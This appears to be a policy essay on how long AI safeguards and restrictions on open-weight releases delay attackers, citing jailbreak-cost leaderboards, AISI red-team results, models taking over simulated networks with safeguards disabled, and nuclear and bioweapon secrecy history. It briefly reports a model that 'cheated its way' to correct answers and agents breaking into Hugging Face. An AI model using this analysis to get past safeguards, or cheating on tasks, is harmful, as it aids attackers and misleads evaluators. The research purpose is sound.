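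A newer comparison, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026), instead measures how much money it takes to find a universal jailbreak. The research nonprofit ran 1,500 combinations of publicly known techniques against each of four models, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200. These were basic attacks, and a determined expert can do better. *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* (Callahan) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

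An attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, as long as it is capable enough for his purpose. If all four models can do what he needs, the safeguards on Claude and GPT-5.6 hardly slow him, because he can get the same help from Grok for $58 and a little time.

### Shared breaks and repairs

The 3,700 hours spent on Anthropic's public challenge equal about two years of full-time work, but the first universal jailbreak appeared within a week because hundreds of people were searching at once. If the person who found it had published it, everyone else could have used it without searching. When 100 criminals share a jailbreak that took six hours to find, the search time averages less than four minutes per criminal.

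A developer can repair a hosted model so that a shared jailbreak stops working sooner. OpenAI states in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, works on a fix and tests again. It also spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, and planned to continue the search after release. The Next Web noted in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that such repairs work only on hosted models.

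When attackers share jailbreaks, the developer has to repair its model much faster to keep up. Suppose attackers need F days to find a new universal jailbreak after each repair, and the developer then needs R days to repair the model. A working jailbreak is available for R/(F + R) of the time. If F is 60 and R is 3, that is about 5 per cent. But if 20 equally capable groups search separately and share what they find, and success is mostly luck, F falls to about three days and a working jailbreak is available half the time. The developer would have to complete each repair in less than four hours to bring this back to 5 per cent.

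Sharing a jailbreak widely also makes it easier for the developer to discover. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the company looks for jailbreaks on social media, pays people to report them, and buys them on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice. Someone who tells nobody may keep using his jailbreak for much longer, but he has to find it without help. A developer may also wrongly believe it has fixed the model. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

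How much harm people can do before a developer repairs a model depends on how long they need its help. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly became available to novices planning a large-scale attack. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, so a developer that could repair the model or restrict access within one month would be in time. They assumed that novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more. A novice who expected a repair might instead ask everything at once and save the answers. He would still lose the model's help with problems that came up later in the laboratory, but the developer would have less time than in the simulation.

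Hackers may need only hours to carry out an attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards disabled, took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to take control of a simulated company network. The network had no security staff to respond, and AISI listed other ways it was easier to attack than a real one. Still, at that speed a hacker could finish four such attacks in a row during a three-day repair, or many more by running copies of the model at once. Developers therefore need to decide quickly which jailbreaks to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, has published a first common method for rating the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

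### Slowing attacks and slowing spread

Once attackers have access to a capability, safeguards that slow each attack reduce the number of attacks and the share that succeed. Slowing the spread of the capability delays when attackers get access. In the earlier 24-month example, safeguards that stopped a quarter of the attacks throughout would lower the chance of a major attack from 21.4 to 16.5 per cent. A six-month delay in access would lower it by the same amount if defenders used all of the extra time.

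Unlike the postponement, these safeguards would stop a quarter of the attacks even if defenders made no preparations. But if an equally capable open-weight model appeared after six months, the overall chance of an attack would fall only to 20.2 per cent.

Making attacks slower does not always make them rarer. If every attacker takes a week longer and nobody gives up or gets caught, just as many attacks happen each year, each a week later. The number falls if the same people carry out one attack after another. If a gang needs 20 hours for each attack and must spend another seven finding a new jailbreak each time, the extra hours mean it can carry out about a quarter fewer attacks. If it can reuse one jailbreak for 50 attacks, the reduction is less than 1 per cent.

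Slowing each attack therefore helps against large numbers of small cyberattacks, as long as repairs keep forcing criminals to find new jailbreaks. Preventing a quarter of the attacks prevents roughly a quarter of the harm, so a safeguard that often fails can still be worth having.

Biological attacks are rare, but a single success could be catastrophic. An attempt may take months, which gives the police and the developer longer to notice it. Developers have also put some of their strongest safeguards on biology. A delay of seven hours would make little difference to someone prepared to spend months in a laboratory. A persistent attacker may get through eventually, so it matters more that access begins after defences such as masks and vaccines are ready.

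Slowing each attack can also slow the spread of access to dangerous capabilities. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break may keep out most novices for much longer. Those it keeps out get access once someone shares a working jailbreak or releases an equally capable open-weight model.

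## Slowing the spread of a capability

An attacker who cannot get past one company's safeguards may get the same capability elsewhere. A rival may offer an equally capable model with laxer safeguards, or a developer may publish the weights of one. Another company may train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Someone may steal a model's weights. As training gets cheaper, more groups can also afford to build an equally capable model.

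### The earliest route

Let T₁, T₂ and so on be the months in which these routes open to a particular attacker. He gains access when the earliest one opens:

T = min(T₁, T₂, T₃, ...)

If a company's safeguards would hold for 24 months, but someone releases an equally capable open-weight model after five months, the safeguards delay a malicious user by only five months. Making them strong enough to last 48 months would not lengthen that delay.

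Closing one of the other routes has the same limit. Suppose attackers could get the capability from an open-weight model in five months, from a distilled model in six, and from a rival's model with weak safeguards in nine. If the open-weight developer agrees to wait a year, this delays attackers by only one month, because they can use the distilled model instead. Preventing the distillation as well would delay them by another three months.

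Nobody knows in advance when each route will open, but when there are several, the first is likely to open early. If five independent routes each have a chance of opening that stays constant over time, with an average wait of 20 months, the average wait for the first is four months. Closing any one of them raises it to five. A developer can therefore gain a little time by closing a route even if it probably would not have opened first.

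The earliest route to a capability also differs between attackers. A foreign intelligence service might steal a model's weights, but a lone student could use them only if the service published them. A skilled hacker might jailbreak a rival's model in a day, while a novice might have to wait for an open-weight model with hardly any safeguards.

### Why a fixed capability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why training gets cheaper and what follows from it. They write the performance of a model, p, as

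p = f(i)

where i is the money its developer spends on computing power for training. The function f improves over time, because chips get cheaper and researchers find algorithms that need less computation. This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year.

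The cost can fall steeply. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that the computation needed for this accuracy halved every nine months. Together these trends would halve the cost every six and a half months and bring $1,000 down to about $6 in four years, close to the actual cost of $5.

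If language models followed the same trend, which is uncertain, a group with $10 million could match a $100 million model after about 22 months, and a group with $1 million could do so after about 43 months. Open-weight models of equal capability have appeared much sooner, because companies with large budgets train them and then give them away. Falling training costs therefore limit how long anyone can deny access to a capability, but waiting for training to become cheaper is rarely the earliest way to get the capabilities of a general-purpose model.

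Training a new model could be the earliest way for specialised biological tools to spread. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power to train that GPT-3 did, though OpenAI developed GPT-3 in the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people develop biological weapons.

The performance effect usually keeps the largest developers ahead. They also keep spending more on training. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, roughly 20 times as much as GPT-3. By the time a smaller company reaches a capability, the largest developers usually have a better model, which defenders might use to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do.

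However, a better model helps less as a task approaches its ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so even the richest company can't do much better at it than a student. A better model may also help little where attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a protein model that cannot find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker model.

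### How far open models trail in hacking

The frontier lag is the time between the first model with a given capability and the first open-weight model that matches it. The most detailed measurement for hacking is a study AISI published in July 2026. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Eighteen tasks needed a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed the skills of someone with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task.

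GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model for hacking when it came out. V4-Pro's lag on this network was therefore longer than AISI's overall result of four to seven months.

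AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has fewer of them than short tasks. A model may also stall because it can't keep a long plan going, even when it has the hacking skill for the next step.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures how far open-weight models lag in general ability with an index that combines many tests. It estimated the lag at three months in an earlier edition and at four months for the period since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's separate hacking index and reports a longer lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

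| What the tests covered | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, AISI's internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Hacking, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
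| Hacking, Epoch's index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| General ability, Epoch's index | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

The lag in hacking may have shrunk since 2025, but Barry's figure is not evidence that it is still shrinking. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what the open models could do, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also cautions against applying its results to other fields, so they don't show how long the ability to help with biological weapons takes to spread.

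These measurements estimate past delays by matching a new open model with an older closed one, but defenders need to know how long an open model will take to match a new closed one. This could take longer than usual after a sudden jump in ability, and AISI did not predict how soon open models would reproduce the large jumps it saw in April 2026.

Open models are often much cheaper to run as well. At the developers' list prices, a run of 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which partly makes up for V4-Pro being less capable.

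### Kimi K3 and the question of reliability

The lag also depends on how reliably an open model must perform before it counts as a match. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript into a working exploit.

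Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a score of 76 per cent for the leading American models. Those models got as far as running an attacker's own code for about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores show what the models could do rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

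On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had completed this network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. The lag was therefore about three months if one success is enough, but Kimi K3 had not caught up if an open model has to match the best closed ones, which succeeded six or seven times in ten.

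An attacker may not need to succeed reliably. One with a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures. The simulated network had no defenders to notice them, but a real network might have some. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this, and Moonshot later released the weights, TechInformed reports.

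### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's website, describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Because Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability, it gave Mythos only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws before attackers had anything similar.

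OpenAI had a comparable model almost immediately. AISI observed a similar jump in GPT-5.5 in the same month, and Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent on AISI's hardest tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. Its safeguards were the ones that AISI's experts broke in six hours. A similarly skilled attacker may therefore have gained access to roughly the same capability only weeks after the Mythos announcement, though novices probably had to wait longer.

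On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company kept GLM-5.2's base model and greatly extended the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks. By Z.ai's own measurements, this raised the score on ExploitBench from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. Z.ai planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, after more safety checks.

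By 29 September, about five months after Anthropic's announcement, Fasano and colleagues had written that models as capable as Mythos "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was testing its own safeguards and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. The GLM-5.3 result has some support from a separate test by the security company Irregular, in which the model refused none of the hacking tasks.

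It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos. Fasano and colleagues say that both are strong at building exploits, but not that they are equally good. A social-media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* gives Mythos 57.2 on ExploitBench, close to Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3. But the post has no named author, and Z.ai evaluated its own model. Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 was only as good as the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos was announced.

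Results on longer attacks also suggest a gap. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Its average success rate was therefore at most 23 per cent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives averages of 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in the same testing framework, although the scenarios may not have been identical.

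In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model relied partly on code it had memorised. Some of its apparent skill may therefore be memory, though Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorised code too.

Open models came closer to the closed ones in other tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a comparison that the Israeli firm A Security published in November. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws planted in new web applications, and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent, as good as or better than all five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. However, each application had only 14 flaws, and scores this high leave little room for a stronger model to score higher.

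Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, gave models two simulated company networks to break into. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81 per cent of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73 per cent. On the harder network, where the attacker had to go through one company to reach another, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. An attempt cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

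Attackers probably gained much of Mythos's ability to write exploits within about five months, but the tests do not show that any open-weight model matches it in every kind of hacking. The best closed models have since improved, as expected from Pilz and colleagues' performance effect. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off, had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, more than twice the time and money that GPT-6.2 Astra needed.

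### How much of the lag a safeguard can claim

If Anthropic had offered Mythos to everyone without safeguards in April, attackers would not have needed to wait for Z.ai. The restriction delayed attackers by as long as Z.ai lagged behind Anthropic.

If L is the lag before an unguarded equal appears and s is the time a safeguard holds against a particular attacker, the delay the safeguard adds is the smaller of the two:

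added delay = min(s, L)

When open models lag safeguarded ones by five months, a safeguard that an expert can break in a day delays the expert by a day. A safeguard that would keep a novice out for two years delays the novice by only five months, because the novice can then use an open model. Delaying open models by another month would make the novice wait a month longer but would not affect the expert. Stronger safeguards would delay the expert for longer, but the novice would still wait only until the open model arrived. Efforts to slow the spread therefore mainly increase the delay for people whom safeguards already keep out.

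For Mythos, this puts the added delay at about five months for people who could not jailbreak GPT-5.5 and had no other way to get a similar model. The delay was much shorter for those who could jailbreak GPT-5.5, and longer for attackers who needed a more capable model than GLM-5.3.

### Limiting distillation and theft

A safeguard might also lengthen the lag if other companies catch up by distilling the model it protects. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. The article suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 was strong on general tests but weak at writing exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot could have collected plenty of answers about ordinary programming but few about attacks.

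If so, the filters would have kept the capability from rival developers as well as individual attackers. But neither institute tested this explanation, and Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. Z.ai's reported gains with GLM-5.3 came from extra training on practice tasks, which suggests a developer may not need another company's exploits to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI can limit distillation by banning accounts that collect answers in bulk, but bans would not stop a rival from developing the same skills itself.

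Someone who steals a model's weights avoids both the filters and the need to train a model. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A theft matters most soon after a model is finished. If an equally capable open-weight model will appear in five months, someone who steals the weights in the first week gets the capability almost five months early, while someone who steals them in the sixth month gains nothing. Companies therefore get the most delay from protecting their newest models, including those they have not released. A thief who publishes the weights is a greater concern than one who keeps them secret, because publication ends the delay for everyone.

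### Holding back or weakening open models

An open-weight developer can directly delay the spread of a capability by publishing the model's weights later. Z.ai did a little of this with GLM-5.3. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes the model's first release as limited to trusted partners. The planned delay before publication was only two weeks, and the extra safety work did not produce safeguards that could withstand simple attacks in Anthropic's tests.

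A much longer wait would have helped only until another open model caught up. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better on average than GLM-5.3 in a test that A Security published about three months after Z.ai's announcement. Withholding GLM-5.3 for a year would therefore have gained about three months at most for the kind of task in that test. Longer delays would require all the leading open-weight developers to wait.

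Governments have done little to slow the spread of capabilities. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary framework reviewed certain closed models for hacking risks but apparently not open ones. Pilz and colleagues propose that developers give the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers. Some defenders would then lose access to useful models. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one of them, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

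Alternatively, a developer could publish a model trained without the dangerous material. An attacker could not then restore the knowledge just by removing the model's refusals. He would have to find the missing papers and train the model on them, or give them to it to read. This should work better for biology, where a developer can filter out papers about particular viruses, than for hacking, which draws on general programming skill. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's hacking ability improved faster than expected as the company scaled up training.

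Developers can also try to build a model so that retraining it to remove its safeguards damages its other abilities. Once someone publishes an altered copy, everyone else can download it, just as they can reuse a shared jailbreak. The added delay therefore depends on the skill of the most capable person willing to publish a copy, rather than on the skill of the average attacker.

AISI says that no current approach guarantees the safety of open models, though several in combination could meaningfully reduce the risk.

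## How long secrecy and controls held back weapons knowledge

Long before AI, governments and scientists tried to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. They kept ideas secret from people who could use them, and controlled materials and equipment to stop people who had the ideas from acting on them. The need for skill also slowed the spread, without any deliberate effort. People can learn some kinds of work only through practice, so someone with full instructions and every ingredient may still fail.

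Anyone building a weapon needs the idea, the materials and the skill, so the last of them to arrive sets the date:

T = max(T_ideas, T_materials, T_skill)

Suppose a government could work out a bomb design in two years but needs six to produce the uranium. Keeping the design secret from it for five years adds no delay, and a spy who steals the design saves it no time. In practice, a government that has the design knows which factories to build and can start on them sooner, so a spy may save some time even when materials are the main obstacle.

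### Fission research, 1939 to 1942

In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard learned that researchers in Europe had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, the reaction could sustain itself and might power a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard tried to keep research on chain reactions from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, rejected his first request for secrecy.

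In March, Fermi and Szilard's group in New York and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris both found that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. Joliot published first, but nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split released, which would show whether a chain reaction was feasible. On 31 March, Szilard's circle cabled Paris with a plan to withhold further results. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

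Joliot refused within a week, and his laboratory's refusal was enough to defeat the plan. He disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would comply, and risked losing the credit that would help him raise money for nuclear power. On 22 April his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

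A second attempt, in 1940, worked much better. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it would be suitable for a reactor, and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi not to publish. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the German government was not trying very hard to build a bomb. The historian David Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that when the armaments minister asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum.

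By the summer of 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee circulated the sensitive ones to a few researchers and promised to publish them later with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit. The government took no part. France's collapse also helped Breit, as physicists who had opposed censorship a few months earlier now accepted it.

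The lack of published papers was itself a sign of secret work. TIME reported at the time that so little unrestricted research remained that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. In Russia, the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. A 1995 review of Holloway's work in The New York Review of Books doubts that the letter would have been enough by itself, since Soviet spies had also obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible.

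### The Soviet bomb

After the Second World War, the United States kept its bomb designs secret, bought up foreign uranium together with Britain, and joined other countries in limiting exports of equipment that might help produce uranium. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

American forecasters had expected the controls to hold longer. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's estimates from 1946, when the agency predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In 1948 a government memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, put the earliest remotely possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. The CIA repeated this forecast five days before the Soviet test. Some scientists' forecasts were even further off. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that Arthur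 Compton, who had directed one of the main wartime laboratories, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

The forecasters trusted the controls too much. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good uranium, and analysts assumed that export restrictions were holding it back further. According to Steury, they discounted evidence that a chemical plant in eastern Germany was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. American factories produced three to five tons a year, and the only plausible use for such large quantities was making uranium metal. The analysts kept to their estimate because the calcium implied more uranium than they believed the Soviets had.

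The uranium shortage had been real, however. Holloway says that in August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would find enough, even though their scientists had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany and shipped it home. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, thought this oxide saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet-occupied part of Germany. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for or mining uranium. If a material is scarce because few people have looked for it, control lasts only until a rich or determined government starts looking.

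Espionage shortened the work by much less than four years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and they copied it. Holloway believes stolen secrets saved them "months or even years", according to Carnegie Corporation (1995). Flerov estimated one or two years at most, because the Soviets still had to make the explosives, reactors and plutonium themselves, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone.

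If these estimates are right, perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet test until about 1950 or 1951. The Soviets spent most of the four years building mines, reactors and factories, and would have needed that time even if the United States had published the design. Kurchatov had aimed for 1947, but the first plutonium production reactor had to close for repairs, among other problems. The Soviets also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which secrecy about the design could not hide.

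The United States did little during the delay to reduce the danger from a second nuclear power. Holloway finds that the American and Soviet governments held no substantive discussions about the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946, and the later negotiations on international control failed. American officials also had less reason to hurry because they expected the delay to last until 1953.

### Britain after the McMahon Act

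British scientists had helped build the first bombs at Los Alamos, but the McMahon Act of 1946 barred the American government from sharing its nuclear secrets, even with Britain. The British government decided in January 1947 to build a bomb and tested one in October 1952, almost six years later. The two countries resumed close cooperation only in 1958.

Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb, although its scientists could draw on what they remembered from Los Alamos. The Soviet project had far more workers, and Stalin had told its leaders to spare no expense. This suggests that effort mattered at least as much as access to secrets. The comparison also makes it hard to say how much the McMahon Act's restrictions delayed Britain, since a richer or more hurried government might have finished sooner under them.

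### What newcomers could design from open literature

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested how well secrecy protected the design of the nuclear bomb. In the Nth Country Experiment, it asked physicists with new doctorates and no experience of weapons work to design a bomb from unclassified publications. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records. Two physicists began the work, a third joined later, and two remained at the end. They could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that no "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" would reveal whether they were on the right track.

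They finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. A supervisor later told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. They had chosen the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem, but two reviewers at the laboratory said a real government might prefer quick results.

The laboratory estimated that these newcomers were in the top quarter of American physics graduates, and it let them use its computers. They could also draw on two decades of published research on explosives and reactors, and they knew that a bomb was possible. *Weekly Document 8* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, questions whether their design deserved so much confidence. The government has blacked out most of the technical criticism, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

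A country with a perfect design would still have had most of the work to do. A consultant to the experiment estimated that a reactor and processing plants to supply the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year, and need several hundred staff. James Frank, who edited the report, also thought that people would learn much less from official blueprints than was commonly imagined. Weapons designers pass on practical knowledge by working together and correcting each other, and much of it is never written down. By 1967, secrecy about the basic design offered much less protection than it once had, but controls on plutonium and enriched uranium still mattered.

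### The gas centrifuge

The gas centrifuge weakened the control of materials. It is a fast-spinning cylinder that helps separate the kind of uranium used in bombs from the rest. Kemp's *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (2009) explains that American engineers led its development at first but abandoned it during the wartime bomb project. German and Austrian scientists whom the Soviets had captured or recruited developed it much further. One of them, Gernot Zippe, left the Soviet Union in 1956 and joined the German firm Degussa. At a conference in 1957 he realised how advanced his Soviet team's designs had been, and he later patented the technology, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*.

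The American government was already trying to stop the spread of centrifuges in 1954, when its occupation authorities in Germany kept Brazil from buying some, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. The archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reports that a contractor later warned that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. In 1960 the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research.

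Secrecy failed when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home in 1975. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The United States and Britain exposed the network in 2003 and 2004, after it had operated for well over a decade.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states can now build basic centrifuges without foreign assistance or materials that exporters can control. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's observation that an earlier enrichment plant used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, according to Kemp, a centrifuge plant that could supply one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a diesel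 generator.

Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering caught up with what had been the state of the art. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources. The remaining difficulty is running a research programme. Libya, which had bought centrifuge technology from Khan, seems to have failed because of its own institutions, and Iraq possibly did too.

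Governments had used the intervening decades to build other defences. They set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to inspect civilian nuclear facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, before centrifuges were within most countries' reach. Kemp thinks the treaty, the stigma attached to nuclear weapons, and the value of good relations with the United States help explain why most countries with centrifuges have stopped short of a bomb. If so, the delay made lasting restraint easier to establish, even though the technology eventually spread.

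### Biological weapons and bird flu

Skill has been a more persistent obstacle to biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) examines the programmes of the Soviet Union, the United States, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She finds that money, equipment and written procedures often did not produce a working weapon. Success depended on specialists who had learned their trade in person and on managers who let different teams solve problems together. Secrecy hindered both, because a programme that hides from inspectors or the police has to restrict what its staff tell each other and cannot easily ask outsiders for help.

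Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody. It did kill people with sarin, a chemical weapon, including in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. The failed biological attacks did not give enough time to the police to stop the cult, since the police raided its headquarters only after the subway attack.

Keeping biological results secret has proved harder. By December 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. That month, an American advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details needed to repeat the work. But Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and officials found no workable way to give the full papers only to people with a good reason to see them.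 In March 2012 the board recommended publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

The restriction lasted about six months. Flu researchers also paused this kind of experiment for a year from January 2012, and the American government introduced new rules for reviewing dangerous research. The delay therefore helped institutions prepare for the next such paper, but was far too short to develop and distribute better protection against the virus.

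### A secret discovery at GCHQ

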